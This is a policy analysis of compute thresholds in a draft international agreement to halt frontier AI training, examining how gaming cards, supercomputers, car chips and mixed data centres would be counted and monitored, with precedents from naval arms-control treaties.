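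The commenter has a valid point, which the driving comparison does not address. The draft lets people keep using models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden run that produced a weaker model would add little to what is already lawful. It could still produce a model that nobody supervises, built with methods the research ban is meant to suppress, and provide a foundation for the next run. Those are reasons to set the limit below the frontier, but they do not require setting it 500 times below.

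Other proposals set much higher thresholds, partly because they require less of the owners they cover. *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to hold off extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set such thresholds for licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^20 FLOP/s as a typical threshold for cluster capacity in regulatory proposals, the same as in President Biden's executive order. The table compares how long a cluster at each threshold, running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, would take to perform the amount of computation at which MIRI's ban begins.

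| Proposed line | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | 8 to 18 | 1.8 to 4 years |
| MIRI draft | 16 | 2 years |
| Online comment | 64 | 6 months |
| *A Narrow Path* (licensing) | ≈100 | 4 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* (licensing) | ≈1,000 | 12 days |
| Figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | ≈101,000 | Under 3 hours |

The cluster thresholds below the second row look lax when judged by MIRI's ban, but these proposals set different training limits. Aguirre's example would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach that cap, so his cluster threshold is far more cautious relative to his training limit than MIRI's is relative to its own.

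The two thresholds that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters and 10^25 FLOP for training, do not fit together in the same way. A cluster just under the first could pass the second in little more than a day. This is tolerable if crossing either threshold only brings closer scrutiny, as in the rules they have in mind. But if a halt relied on the same thresholds, someone with a cluster just below the cluster threshold could exceed the training threshold before an inspector could arrive.

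Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss capping how many chips can communicate with each other, using slow cables or limits built into the chips. They doubt this would work for long, because an owner can split a large run into pieces that each obey the cap. They would use it only alongside mechanisms that track total computation over time.

### What the number takes for granted

The cluster-size threshold of 16 follows from the limit of 10^24 FLOP once someone has chosen a utilisation, a number format and a length of time. The formula cannot be used to determine whether 10^24 FLOP is itself a safe limit.

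In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training computation is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. If a regulator overlooks a risky model because its training used too little computation, somebody may still notice the problem later and act. The MIRI draft relies on the measure much more heavily, because an uncovered cluster can produce models that nobody outside ever examines.

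The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that little evidence supports the limit. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and adopting the draft's thresholds would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training grows. But researchers can't tell from those errors whether a model can design a weapon or do AI research, and the laws hold only while methods and data stay fixed. The institute's post suggests that better forecasts might become possible once a halt had stopped progress on both.

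Another online commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak could do that much computation in 27 hours. The commenter concluded that no treaty could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it. If this guess is right, thresholds of 8, 16 and 64 would all fail.

The number also depends on the assumption that running existing models is acceptable. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained an AI that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They wrote this about the models of 2025 but imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, so people could lawfully keep using whatever models companies had built by then.

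The training-time formula cannot produce a threshold for that situation, because a running model can do harm before it has performed any particular total of operations. The relevant quantity would be how many copies a cluster can run and how fast they work. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for one copy of DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit form, which could probably serve hundreds of users at once. Aguirre's example limits running AI to 10^20 FLOP/s, which is more than 6,000 times the 16-bit capacity of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

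## Exempting consumer graphics cards and other single chips

A household with one gaming card is far below a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. But a few dozen gaming cards in one room can exceed it. Because these cards can do much of the same work as data-centre chips, a coverage rule has to specify whether they count.

Gaming cards are cheap for their speed. NVIDIA's fastest, the RTX 5090, cost $1,999 at its launch in 2025 and counts as 0.42 H100-equivalents. That is about $4,700 per H100-equivalent, compared with $30,000 for an H100. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 report from the American think tank IAPS, likewise estimated that top gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs.

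Millions of households own gaming cards, and inspecting them would require searching people's homes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends excluding consumer-scale computing from many hardware controls, to limit harm to privacy and avoid concentrating power. However, people could use exempt cards to get around the rules. IAPS examined this risk for US export controls by simulating how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their comparison of enforcement methods and leave open for later research whether anyone could use them to violate an agreement.

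### How many cards make a covered cluster

The table applies the MIRI draft's limits on speed and memory to five gaming cards, using specifications from NVIDIA and each card's highest TPP.

| Card | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Cards needed to exceed the speed limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,278 | 0.14 | 24 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
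| RTX 5070 (2025) | 1,975 | 0.12 | 12 | 129 | 107 |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 | 38 | 41 |

An owner could therefore keep 37 RTX 5090s outside monitored facilities. Forty of them would have 1,280 GB of memory, so the two limits nearly coincide for this card. The limits differ more for the RTX 3090, since an owner could keep 111 if the memory on gaming cards did not count, but only 53 if it did.

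At the launch price, 38 RTX 5090s would have cost $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. But in September the cheapest American listings were above $5,000 each, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026), so 38 cards would cost more than $190,000.

These counts somewhat overstate how useful gaming cards are for training. Training usually requires a chip to keep its running totals in 32-bit precision, which halves the speed at which an RTX 5090 multiplies 16-bit numbers but doesn't slow an H100. At that slower speed, it would take 76 cards to exceed the limit. Gaming cards also have to exchange data through the computer's expansion slot, at about a seventh of the speed of an H100's links. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast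 by 2035. A cluster of gaming cards would still work, but it would be slow and awkward to run.

### Aarne and Petrie's case for an exemption

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect governments and major companies to comply, because data-centre inspectors and intelligence agencies would quickly notice anyone using gaming cards on a large scale. Other buyers would struggle to stockpile cards, since there are probably too few and anyone who bought a large share would stand out. Criminals could still get enough cards to run or adjust a model, but would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's parameters if secure hardware protected them.

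Aarne and Petrie argue that if even small numbers of cards turned out to be dangerous, governments could not practically recall the ones people already owned. Restricting new sales would then achieve little, and the police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the danger anyway. As a condition of the exemption, states should make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to prevent stockpiling.

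A site with thousands of cards would plausibly be noticed, but 38 cards would fit in a garage. Aarne and Petrie also observed in 2025 that major companies did not use gaming cards despite their low cost, but reports since then suggest otherwise. TweakTown reported that RTX 5090s were going into AI servers in bulk. GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* argues that the card should no longer be called one if AI companies buy it by the pallet.

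Companies turn to these cards partly because they cannot get anything better. IAPS predicted that Chinese use of consumer GPUs would depend on the supply of alternatives. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) describes compliant cards and chips rented abroad as China's two routes to NVIDIA's computing power, and finds that both are running short. A treaty that moved data-centre chips into monitored facilities would create a similar shortage for anyone trying to cheat.

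**Bulk buying is noticeable.** Cryptocurrency miners bought gaming cards in bulk in 2020 and 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China*. The resulting shortage was obvious, but nobody could tell from it where a particular miner kept his cards.

Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document a random sample of their sales. Their formula for a similar check on factory output shows how well this might work. If officials check a fraction p of all cards sold, the chance that they check at least one of a buyer's n cards is:

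1 − (1 − p)^n

Checking one card in 1,000 would almost certainly pick out a buyer of 10,000 cards, but would pick out a buyer of 38 only about 4 per cent of the time. Officials would have to check one card in 17 to have a 90 per cent chance of picking out the smaller buyer. They would then still have to find something wrong in the paperwork.

Aarne and Petrie cite the IAPS report for their claim that there are too few cards, but it supports them only in part. IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. Such a stockpile would not be enough to keep up with the frontier, which is Aarne and Petrie's concern, but it would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2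 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

People could still run powerful open models on hardware below the threshold. By late 2026, the best models with public parameters were only some months behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and accept that nobody can stop people from using those already released. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and fits on three RTX 5090s. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 500 GB of memory in 4-bit form, or 16 of these cards, which total 6.8 H100-equivalents and are well under the threshold.

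So this premise has failed, but that matters less under the MIRI draft than under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, because the draft allows people to run existing models. It does limit further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP. At half of their peak 8-bit speed, 37 RTX 5090s could reach that limit in 75 days, or in about 150 days if they kept running totals in 32-bit precision. A single card would need more than seven years. The number of cards one person has therefore matters far more than whether people own them at all.

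Recalling the graphics cards already in people's homes is impractical, but this matters little for a halt that lasts decades. The RTX 5090 has about three times the TPP of the RTX 3090, which came out less than five years earlier. After 20 years, most of today's cards would have failed or become obsolete, and limits on new cards would largely determine what people owned.

### Gaming cards under US export rules

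The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, which exceeded the limit of 4,800 that the 2023 US definition applies to every chip, including gaming cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reports that NVIDIA listed the card beside the H100 in a regulatory filing on the affected products.

Gaming cards above the limit still have an easier route to China than data-centre chips do. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* lets an exporter ship after giving 25 days' notice, unless the agency demands a licence. The exporter must state the chip's TPP and performance density and provide a datasheet or similar evidence of how the maker markets it. The agency's guidance allows only one end user per notice and does not let a distributor take part. The process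 might therefore suit an order from a film studio, but it is poorly suited to a shop selling cards to the public.

NVIDIA instead made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its performance density is about 7.7, so the US definition would have covered the same card if NVIDIA had marketed it for data centres. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that if a company redesigned an AI chip around a cut-off, she would control it the next day, but PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported that NVIDIA could keep selling the 4090D. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, reportedly kept its TPP under 4,800 while retaining all of the RTX 5090's memory and memory bandwidth, much as the H20 did among data-centre chips.

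Buyers also adapt cards marketed to consumers for use in AI. Tom's Hardware mentions many reports of people dismantling RTX 3080s, 3090s and 4090s and rebuilding them for AI and data centres. IAPS describes Chinese workshops that upgrade the memory or change the card's shape. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops salvaging parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modifying them by hand. Some workshops reportedly double an RTX 4090's memory to 48 GB. It would take 27 of these modified cards to exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit, compared with 54 standard ones, so an inspector could not rely on the model number alone.

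Gaming cards are also named in a US criminal case in which prosecutors accuse a Californian technology executive of using false paperwork to smuggle servers to China (Connor, 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*).

IAPS nonetheless advised the US government to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because it knew of no technical test that chip designers could not get around. It also wanted officials to refuse the easier route for any future gaming card well suited to large AI jobs. That was reasonable advice for slowing one country's purchases. A treaty needs the distinction less, because it can limit how many chips people hold as well as which ones they buy.

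### Four forms of exemption

An exemption could depend on the type of product, the speed of each chip, the number of chips someone owns, or limits built into the card. The table shows how three of these criteria would apply to different owners.

| Owner | Product type: gaming cards exempt | Speed: chips below 1 H100-equivalent exempt | Number: holdings up to 16 H100-equivalents exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
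| Student with one RTX 5090 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Gaming café with 40 RTX 5090s | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| AI company with 1,000 RTX 5090s | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| AI company with 1,000 H20s | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Researcher with one B200 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

An exemption by product type is the simplest kind to explain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on securing exported AI chips, defend it as applying only to data-centre GPUs. But such an exemption would reward makers for selling AI hardware as gaming cards, and it would also cover a company that owns 1,000 gaming cards.

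A limit on each chip's speed is easier to check, but buyers can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* reports that Chinese companies did this with chips that complied with US export controls.

An exemption based on how many chips an owner has tracks the danger most closely, because a training run depends on total capacity. The main drawback is that someone has to keep track of who owns how many chips. A gaming café with many cards would also lose the exemption, even though it is doing nothing wrong. A treaty could let such a business register its cards and keep them in place, subject to occasional visits, as long as the cards stayed in separate gaming computers.

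Limits built into the card would reduce the need for records. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on cards that can run any software or have fast networking, so that most people would buy something closer to a games console. Software limits have been unreliable, though. In 2021 NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that defeated the limiter on most cards that had one. Leaving out hardware is more durable because a software update can't restore it. For example, the RTX 3090 had a connector for a fast direct link to a second card, and NVIDIA dropped it from the RTX 4090 and 5090.

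### Desktop AI machines and large-memory computers

Some products, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation card, are neither gaming cards nor data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered three million of these cards for AI, despite warnings that only a tenth of the orders could be filled. An exemption for everything outside the data-centre range would have covered all three million.

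Other machines are built for people who want to run AI at their desks. By commonly reported specifications, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a computer small enough to carry in one hand, counts as about 0.13 H100-equivalents but has 128 GB of memory. A cluster would need 127 of them to exceed the MIRI draft's speed limit but only 11 to exceed its memory limit. There is no good reason to treat NVIDIA's larger DGX Station as a consumer product, since it puts a current data-centre chip in a desktop case and counts as almost four H100-equivalents. Five of them would make a covered cluster.

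Apple's 2025 Mac Studio is harder to classify. Buyers could order it with 512 GB of memory, shared between its CPU and graphics processor, but it is less than a tenth as fast as an H100. If shared memory counted as accelerator memory, a video editor who owned three of these computers would have a covered cluster, but never counting it would also exempt the DGX Spark from the memory limit. A treaty could count shared memory only in machines with a TPP of at least 1,600, the lowest limit in the US definition. That rule would include the Spark and exclude the Mac.

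One contributor to the MIRI draft has written online that banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, but banning ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible. Laptops are starting to share the Mac Studio's design, so the definition of memory may affect more people than the treatment of gaming cards.

### Watching sales or registering chips

The MIRI draft bases its exemption on the number of chips, not on the type of product. Any chip can stay where it is unless it is part of a covered cluster.

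Its wording does not always fit that aim. The draft counts chips in the same place together, whoever owns them, so a student residence or a shop stockroom with 38 RTX 5090s could be a covered cluster. Another article requires every new AI chip to be monitored until it is installed in a declared cluster. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs, so read literally, this article would stop people from taking new gaming cards home. Selling a used card would require 14 days' notice and official approval. Scher and colleagues want to spare hobbyists, so they presumably intend none of this, but that would have to be spelled out in an annex.

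It is also unclear whether the duty to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales depends on the size of each chip or of each sale, because the notes to the draft apply it to sales "in excess of 1 H100-equivalent". If the threshold applies to each chip, sellers could ignore every gaming card, the A100, the H20 and even the H100, which equals exactly 1. If it applies to each sale, the duty would cover a sale of three RTX 5090s but not two, so a buyer could collect 38 of them in 19 purchases without triggering it.

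Scher and colleagues decided against registering every such chip, partly because they expect the first inventory to miss few of them and whistleblowers to help expose new clusters. Neither reason is very convincing. The inventory includes only chips in covered clusters, so it would not show how many were outside them. And someone who builds a cluster of graphics cards at home may have no colleagues to report it.

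Registration looks worthwhile for data-centre chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry to which manufacturers would report the number, specifications and destinations of the high-performance chips they make. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find the great majority of data-centre chips fairly easily, since a few large companies hold most of them and already keep records for export controls. A treaty could extend registration to workstation cards and machines like the DGX Station, whose buyers are mostly businesses.

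Registering every gaming card would involve far more people, and the register would soon be out of date as owners resold cards or threw them away. Limiting how many one person can buy would be less intrusive. The United States already limits purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Buyers must show identification, pharmacies record each sale, and the law caps how much each person may buy in a month. Criminals responded by sending groups of people from shop to shop, each buying a legal amount. Someone collecting gaming cards could do the same, but with a limit of four top cards a year, they would need ten buyers to get 38 within a year, and any of those buyers could go to the police.

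## Scientific supercomputers and other special-purpose machines

Unlike gaming cards, which are hard to cover because millions of people own them, supercomputers are few and mostly easy to find. But their owners include nuclear weapons laboratories and others with strong reasons to want an exemption. The MIRI draft gives them no exemption. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered chip clusters.

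### Six machines converted

The table shows how far some well-known machines exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Except for LineShine's, each peak figure is the number of chips multiplied by their dense 16-bit speed. El Capitan's chip count comes from *Reference Systems*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's (LLNL) guide to its computers, and Lux's comes from OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Figures marked ≈ rely at least partly on commonly reported specifications.

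The last column uses HPL-MxP, a test that solves a huge set of equations mostly in low-precision number formats. The scores come from *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), TOP500's announcement of its June supercomputer ranking. Dividing a score by the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s gives a rough lower bound on how many H100s the machine is equivalent to, because machines don't reach their peak speed in practice.

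| Machine | Main processors | H100-equivalents at peak | H100-equivalents in HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Argonne, US) | ≈63,700 Intel GPUs | ≈54,000 | 11,700 |
| El Capitan (Livermore, US) | 44,544 AMD MI300As | ≈44,000 | 16,900 |
| JUPITER Booster (Jülich, Germany) | ≈24,000 NVIDIA GH200s | ≈24,000 | – |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge, US) | ≈37,900 AMD MI250Xs | ≈15,000 | 11,500 |
| LineShine (Shenzhen, China) | ≈45,000 CPUs | ≈11,000 | 8,000 |
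| Lux (Oak Ridge, US, 2026) | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355Xs | ≈10,000 | – |

Even Lux has more than 600 times the threshold. At half its peak 8-bit speed, it would take 28 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the draft's ban begins. The draft leaves sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents in place, so none of these machines would have to move, but all of them would have inspectors.

LineShine has no GPUs. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) describes its LX2 processor as a CPU with matrix instructions and 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory in the package. Its 64-bit speed of 60.3 TFLOP/s gives a TPP of about 3,860, a quarter of an H100's. The peak figure in the table is based on this TPP. US export law covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 if their performance density is at least 1.6. The LX2 would need more than 2,400 square millimetres of silicon to fall below that density,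 and its two compute dies can hardly exceed 1,700 in total, so a treaty that borrowed those limits would probably include it.

The same limits would leave out Dane, a Livermore machine with about 3,000 Intel server CPUs. Those CPUs can also multiply matrices, and together they amount to roughly 350 H100-equivalents. The phrase "every supercomputer" would include Dane, but the draft's definition of an AI chip might not cover its CPUs.

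### Why the hardware does not reveal the work

A weather simulation advances in many small time steps, and rounding errors in one step carry over into the next. Programmers therefore usually use 64-bit numbers for simulations, while AI training works well with 16 or 8 bits. But chipmakers put the circuits for both on the same chip. Each MI355X in Lux can do 78 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 5,000 in 8-bit.

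National laboratories now buy such chips for both purposes. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* (2025) announced Lux as a machine for large-scale AI training, and OLCF also offers it for simulation. Its partitions will change size with demand, so an inspector could not mark off one part of the machine as scientific. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos that use Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 product line for AI.

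Low-precision arithmetic is not a reliable sign of AI either. HPL-MxP computes mostly in low-precision formats and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy, and some scientific programs use the same method. Much science also now relies on AI. *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing* (Stevens, 2026) reports that molecular discovery that once took five months now takes a week on the university's machines.

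### Four ways to treat supercomputers

One option is to monitor laboratories' machines where they are. Laboratories would keep them, and other states would have some assurance about how the machines are used. The draft allows inspectors to require a declaration of each job and to rerun a sample to check the declarations. Lux already uses scheduling software that could supply much of the record. A state could still disguise training as simulation, or refuse to hand over a program on grounds of secrecy.

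Some of the draft's cheaper methods would work poorly here. Slow cables between chips, meant to prevent training, would also severely slow large simulations, which exchange data constantly. The draft also lets the technical body restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work. At half its official peak speed, El Capitan would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six hours using 8-bit arithmetic, and would still reach it in about eight days if restricted to 64-bit.

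**A list of named machines** would spare negotiators from having to define a supercomputer, and an inspector would only have to check that each machine had its listed chips. But if the list named the machines to be covered, a state could leave some out, and the public record would not expose every omission. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several machines in the top performance class but no longer took part in the ranking. China's LineShine then first appeared in the ranking in June 2026, in first place. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China.

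Exempting machines by name would also exempt everyone who uses them. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half the time on its Lux supercomputer for paying public and private partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months. Each node has eight chips, so at half of peak 8-bit speed the minimum purchase provides about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 12 banned training runs. A state could also replace an exempt machine's chips with faster ones and keep its name.

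Exempting machines by declared use would benefit climate scientists and drug researchers most. But inspectors would still have to monitor the exempt machines, as they would under a use-based definition of AI chips, because a state could declare any AI project to be climate research.

A rule could exempt machines that are strong in 64-bit arithmetic but weak in AI formats. An inspector could compare a machine's HPL-MxP score with its score on TOP500's main 64-bit test. In the TOP500 results, the HPL-MxP score was 3.6 times the 64-bit score for China's LineShine, 8.4 times for Frontier, 9.2 for El Capitan and 11.5 for Aurora. The highest ratio on the list was 24.4, for a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. A maximum ratio of five would exempt only LineShine among the leading machines, so China would gain and the United States would presumably object.

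A ratio also ignores a machine's size. At its measured HPL-MxP speed, LineShine could perform 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, or in six days if training ran at a quarter of that speed. A state could also make its machines look weaker by switching off the short number formats before the test. Without this manipulation, fewer new machines would qualify, because the gap between 16-bit and 64-bit speeds is growing. By AMD's specifications, 16-bit arithmetic is about 8 times as fast as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic on Frontier's chips, 16 times on El Capitan's and 32 times on Lux's.

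Coverage in place is the only one of the four options that would reliably prevent a banned run on machines of this size, but it depends on access that some owners will resist.

### Weapons laboratories and military computing

El Capitan mainly runs simulations for the programme that certifies the ageing US nuclear stockpile, according to HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World’s Most Powerful Supercomputer*. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computing unrelated to AI. They would still require verification at such sites but let the technical body adapt it, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules.

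The main difficulty remains that the draft requires the technical body to give everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A record of El Capitan's jobs would therefore go to China, and rerunning one of them could mean handing over weapons code. Civilian laboratories have a milder form of this problem. Lux's security rules allow export-controlled data, and OLCF plans to add support for military technical data and health records.

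Inspectors could stay outside the secure area and measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues expect such measurements to give some clues, but think real assurance would probably also require methods such as cameras, inspectors or mechanisms on the chips. A large simulation and a training run can both keep thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for days, so they may be hard to tell apart from outside.

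Lighter checks at military sites would give a state a reason to move a secret AI project onto a military base. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal checks could also weaken the agreement if members thought them unfair. A treaty could cap the total capacity each state may keep under lighter checks, but a cap low enough to prevent a quick banned training run would rule out lighter checks for El Capitan. The two powers would then have to accept fuller checks on their largest weapons computers, replace them with smaller ones, or develop a device that both trusted to detect training without revealing anything else.

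### University clusters just above the threshold

A university laboratory with 24 H100s would need about 16 months to reach 10^24 FLOP on the draft's assumptions, and it probably has no military secrets. But the draft would still move the laboratory's chips to a larger site.

Many scientists already use distant supercomputers over the network, so the move might cause them little more than some disruption. It would be worse for a laboratory whose microscope or telescope sends large amounts of data to a server next door. One solution would be to let each university combine its clusters in a single declared machine room on campus. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and most campuses would meet that standard. The number of sites is a harder limit, because the technical body can require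 further consolidation if there are too many to monitor.

Restricting precision could work at this scale, although it fails for El Capitan. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 does at most 67 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. If the laboratory's 24 chips could use only 64-bit arithmetic, they would need about 39 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. As many as 470 chips with the same restriction would need two years, which MIRI considers acceptable for 16 unrestricted H100s. A treaty could let such clusters stay where they are, with occasional visits.

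The restriction would have to be physical or well protected, since owners have defeated software limits on gaming cards. The restricted hardware would also be useless to the growing share of departments that want to use AI in their research.

### Chips in cars and medical devices

The draft has no separate rule for chips built into other products. Because it counts chips in the same place together, a car park with 250 Teslas with the 2019 driving computer would exceed the threshold. NVIDIA's newer Thor car computer is roughly a quarter of an H100-equivalent by commonly reported specifications, so about 65 cars with it would also exceed the threshold.

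Moving these chips to a data centre would defeat their purpose. A car has to brake without waiting for a network connection, and a medical scanner may need its own processor to turn measurements into images. An exemption is therefore unavoidable, but it should apply only to chips installed in a finished product. Otherwise a state could order far more driving computers than it needed for its cars and assemble the surplus into a cluster. Inspectors could check for this by comparing a factory's chip purchases with the number of vehicles it produced and the spare parts it held.

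The exemption should also end if the owner or manufacturer uses the products together as a computer. Elon Musk has suggested using parked Teslas to run AI models. A million cars with the 2019 computer would together provide about 70,000 H100-equivalents, though their slow connections would make them much better at running models than at training them. The draft's condition about chips that "are networked to perform workloads together" already covers this case.

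### Permitting a use without exempting the hardware

Carmakers also need large clusters to train their driving software, and medical companies may need them to develop diagnostic tools. Without exempting any chips, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

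An exception could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either way, the chips would stay in a monitored facility, so inspectors would be monitoring the run if a developer started training a general-purpose model while claiming it was driving software. The technical body could then withdraw its permission.

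Exempting the carmaker's hardware would remove that protection, because nobody would be monitoring it when the engineers started a different job on it. Permitting a use has a weakness too, because categories like "medical technology" are broad. A model that answers patients' questions may be a general language model with some medical training, and the draft does not specify how specialised a model must be to qualify. An annex could require tests of what the finished model can do outside its field.

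### Housing AI chips with other computers

Under the draft, states would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips in the same declared facilities as unrelated non-AI hardware. Scher and colleagues want this separation because it makes it easier to verify what the AI chips are doing. If a building also contains thousands of ordinary servers, for instance, its total electricity use reveals less about the AI chips. They cite the 1991 START I treaty, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason.

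The clause exempts "ancillary" hardware, which presumably includes the CPUs that feed data to GPUs. El Capitan needs some such exception because each of its chips has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU units that share a single memory, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. Dane is harder to call ancillary because it is a separate machine with its own work, so Livermore might have to house it apart from El Capitan and from Matrix, a smaller machine with 112 H100s. At Oak Ridge, Lux and Frontier share a file system so that scientists can generate simulation data on Frontier and then use it to train a model on Lux. Putting the two machines at separate sites would make that work slower and more expensive.

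Scher and colleagues write that the clause on separating AI chips from other computers is not strictly necessary and may not be desirable. Data centres often mix the two, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. That seems right for existing supercomputer centres, because inspectors could meter the power and network traffic of each row of cabinets instead of the whole building. The clause makes more sense for new facilities, where separation costs little if the architects plan for it.

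## How arms control treaties define and count limited items

Like AI chips, some of the items limited by earlier arms control treaties were hard to count. Negotiators had to agree how many warheads to count on a missile they could not open, and whether a troop carrier with half its seats missing still counted as one. They relied largely on counting rules, which set how states attribute and add up items regardless of the items' actual state at a given moment.

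### Warship tonnage

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Its text, published in the official series Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), caps any battleship at 35,000 tons and the replacement battleship fleets of the two largest navies at 525,000 tons each. So that all five navies would weigh their ships in the same way, the treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. It also defined a ton as 2,240 pounds.

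Leaving out fuel helped navies whose ships had to cross oceans, because the fuel needed for long range did not count against their allowance. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that no ship was ever in this condition but considers the definition a useful compromise. A chip's dense peak speed is similar, since chips do not reach it in practice but every maker calculates it the same way.

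The treaty's rules for smaller warships worked less well. A new ship counted as a capital ship, and towards the battleship total, if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Cruisers had to stay within both limits, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Most British cruisers of the First World War had weighed less than 6,000 tons. After 1922 the five navies built more than 50 cruisers with 8-inch guns and an official weight of between 9,000 and 10,000 tons. Some weighed more than their governments admitted, and Italy's Zara class exceeded the limit by well over 1,000 tons. The treaty provided for an exchange of figures on the largest ships, but not for inspectors.

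In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan responded to the cruiser race by capping each country's total cruiser tonnage and allowing themselves at most 15, 18 and 12 cruisers respectively with guns above 6.1 inches. The cheating continued under these limits, as Japan declared its next cruisers, the Mogami class, at 8,500 tons each, when most estimates put them at more than 11,000.

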